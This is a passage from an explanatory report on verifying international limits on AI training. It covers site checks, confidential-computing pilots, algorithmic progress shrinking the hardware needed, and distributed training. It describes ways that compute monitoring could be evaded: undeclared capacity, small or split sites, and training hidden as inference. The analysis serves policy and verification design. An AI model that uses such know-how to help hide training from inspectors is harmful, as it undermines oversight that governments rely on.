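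A check that a site only serves customers has to account for nearly all of the site's capacity. Suppose a site with 100,000 H100s declares that it only serves customers, and the verifier can confirm this for 95% of the site's computing. The other 5% could perform 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is above the European Union's threshold for systemic risk.

In 2026 these systems are still prototypes. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips and a separate test by the start-up Lucid Computing, in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. Amodo builds this equipment, so it has an interest in promoting it. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that monitoring systems must become strong enough to withstand attacks by governments.

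Simpler checks are closer to ready. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined ran code they had all inspected on data they kept private from each other. The demonstration used confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that protects data during processing. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, and expects a more complete system to take a few years.

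That would be too slow if AI agents became as dangerous as Amodei fears within 6 to 12 months. An agreement reached in that time would have to rely mainly on inspectors. MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology if governments are willing to allow it. As a last resort, a country could switch off its chips and let inspectors confirm it. That would be convincing, but Barnett points out that the country would lose the income from serving models.

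### How quickly the sites could shrink

As training methods improve, smaller sites can reach the same capability. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP of training in 2026, which 100,000 H100s could perform in 100 days. The site would need about 100 megawatts, so satellites would probably find it. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 each year, a rate that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces to a 2024 study. After three years, the compute needed would be 22 times lower (2.8³), and a site with about 4,600 H100s could do the training in the same 100 days.

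The best current estimate is much faster. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses that the compute needed falls about 10-fold a year, counting both pretraining and post-training, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fall over three years | H100s needed after three years | Time until the site needs less than 10 MW |
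|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8-fold | 12,500 | 40 months |
| 2.8-fold | 22-fold | 4,600 | 27 months |
| 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 100 | 12 months |
| 50-fold | 125,000-fold | 1 | 7 months |

At Ho's central estimate, satellites would stop being reliable after one year rather than more than two. After three years, the necessary chips would fit in a shipping container. OpenAI's computing power per watt has risen by about a third each year. If hardware efficiency keeps improving at that rate, the electricity needed would fall another 2.4-fold over three years.

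The lower rows of the table are arithmetic, not forecasts. A single H100 doesn't have enough memory to train a frontier model. Ho stresses that the data behind all such estimates are poor, and that much of the progress comes from better training data, including data made with other models. Some methods also save less compute in small runs. Replacing an older type of network with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP but only 6.3-fold at 10^15. Ho calculates that the results in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* imply an improvement of only 2.23-fold a year at 10^23 FLOP, or 11-fold over three years.

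Other evidence suggests sites could shrink faster. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an estimate above the top of Ho's interval, and AI systems are already speeding up research. Barnett therefore thinks an agreement meant to last more than a few months would probably have to restrict some AI research as well as training runs. Governments would find the research restrictions hard to verify, especially if AI systems did the research.

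The size of site that verifiers need to find also depends on the agreement's limit. Among the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, the outright bans start at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a run at the upper limit would take 290,000 H100s and about 290 megawatts. A run at the lower limit would take 290 H100s, which is far too few for satellites to find reliably.

### Few large sites or many smaller ones

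If scaling continues, the largest runs will be easy to find, because few companies could build the sites they need and none could hide them. Belfield projected in 2024 that a run in 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 FLOP, tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power. Governments that only wanted to limit the most capable models could keep inspectors at every site of this size.

If an agreement aimed to prevent a particular capability, continued scaling would make it harder to verify. At the end of 2025, the world's chips could perform about 500 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. If the world's compute kept tripling each year and the compute needed for that capability fell 2.8-fold a year, the chips could perform the equivalent of about 300,000 such runs at once by the end of 2028. Most of the chips would belong to large companies, but a verifier would need to know about the rest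 too.

If scaling slows, more developers may have sites nearly as large as the largest. Satellites could still find most of them, since even a $3 billion cluster, which would be near the top in Epoch AI's conservative scenario, would need about 83 megawatts if it used H100s. The main difficulty would be getting access to the sites, because they would have more owners in more countries. Two countries can inspect each other under a single arrangement, but ten countries would need 45 arrangements if every pair did the same. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral arms control treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while multilateral ones used an international institution about half the time.

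Older chips would also matter for longer, and if neoclouds went bankrupt, their chips could end up with many small buyers. Barnett suggests that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage these buyers to rent computing from cloud companies instead. This would keep the chips in a few large data centres but also give cloud companies more power over smaller developers.

### When training and serving look alike

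A shift to inference makes it harder to tell what a site is for, because serving customers, generating training data and reinforcement learning all involve running a model. Amodo's example of a claim that a verifier could check is that a site is doing inference and not training. Even if that claim were true, the site could be producing training data. To find out, the verifier would need to know who received the model's outputs and what they did with them.

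Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, a verifier has to watch much smaller sites, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Barnett therefore favours stopping such models before anyone trains them.

Extra inference doesn't remove all the advantages of monitoring large sites. If a model is dangerous only when it reasons for a very long time, it may need so many chips that it can run only in data centres that inspectors already monitor. Running thousands of copies of a model to do AI research may also require data centres of that size. Inspectors there would have to monitor how people use existing models as well as whether anyone is training new ones.

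### Training spread over several sites

Developers can also divide a training run between data centres. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, and then the sites average their changes. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) explains that when the sites share these changes rarely enough, the connection between them no longer slows the run.

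Splitting the largest training runs across sites mostly changes how a verifier counts compute. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run spread across a dozen sites, averaging more than 800 megawatts each. Satellites could easily find every site, but inspectors would have to add up the compute used at all of them. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they turn to this approach.

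Training over the internet, with many small data centres or individual volunteers, is much further behind. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, the largest models trained this way used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. If methods improved 10-fold a year, a run with the same compute could match today's frontier models in three years. At 2.8-fold a year, it would take nearly seven. Both estimates assume that new methods work as well over the internet as in a single data centre.

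Governments could respond by monitoring smaller groups of chips or limiting the memory of unmonitored ones, as Barnett suggests. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would monitor any group more powerful than 16 H100s. A limit that low would bring university laboratories and small companies under the agreement along with frontier developers.
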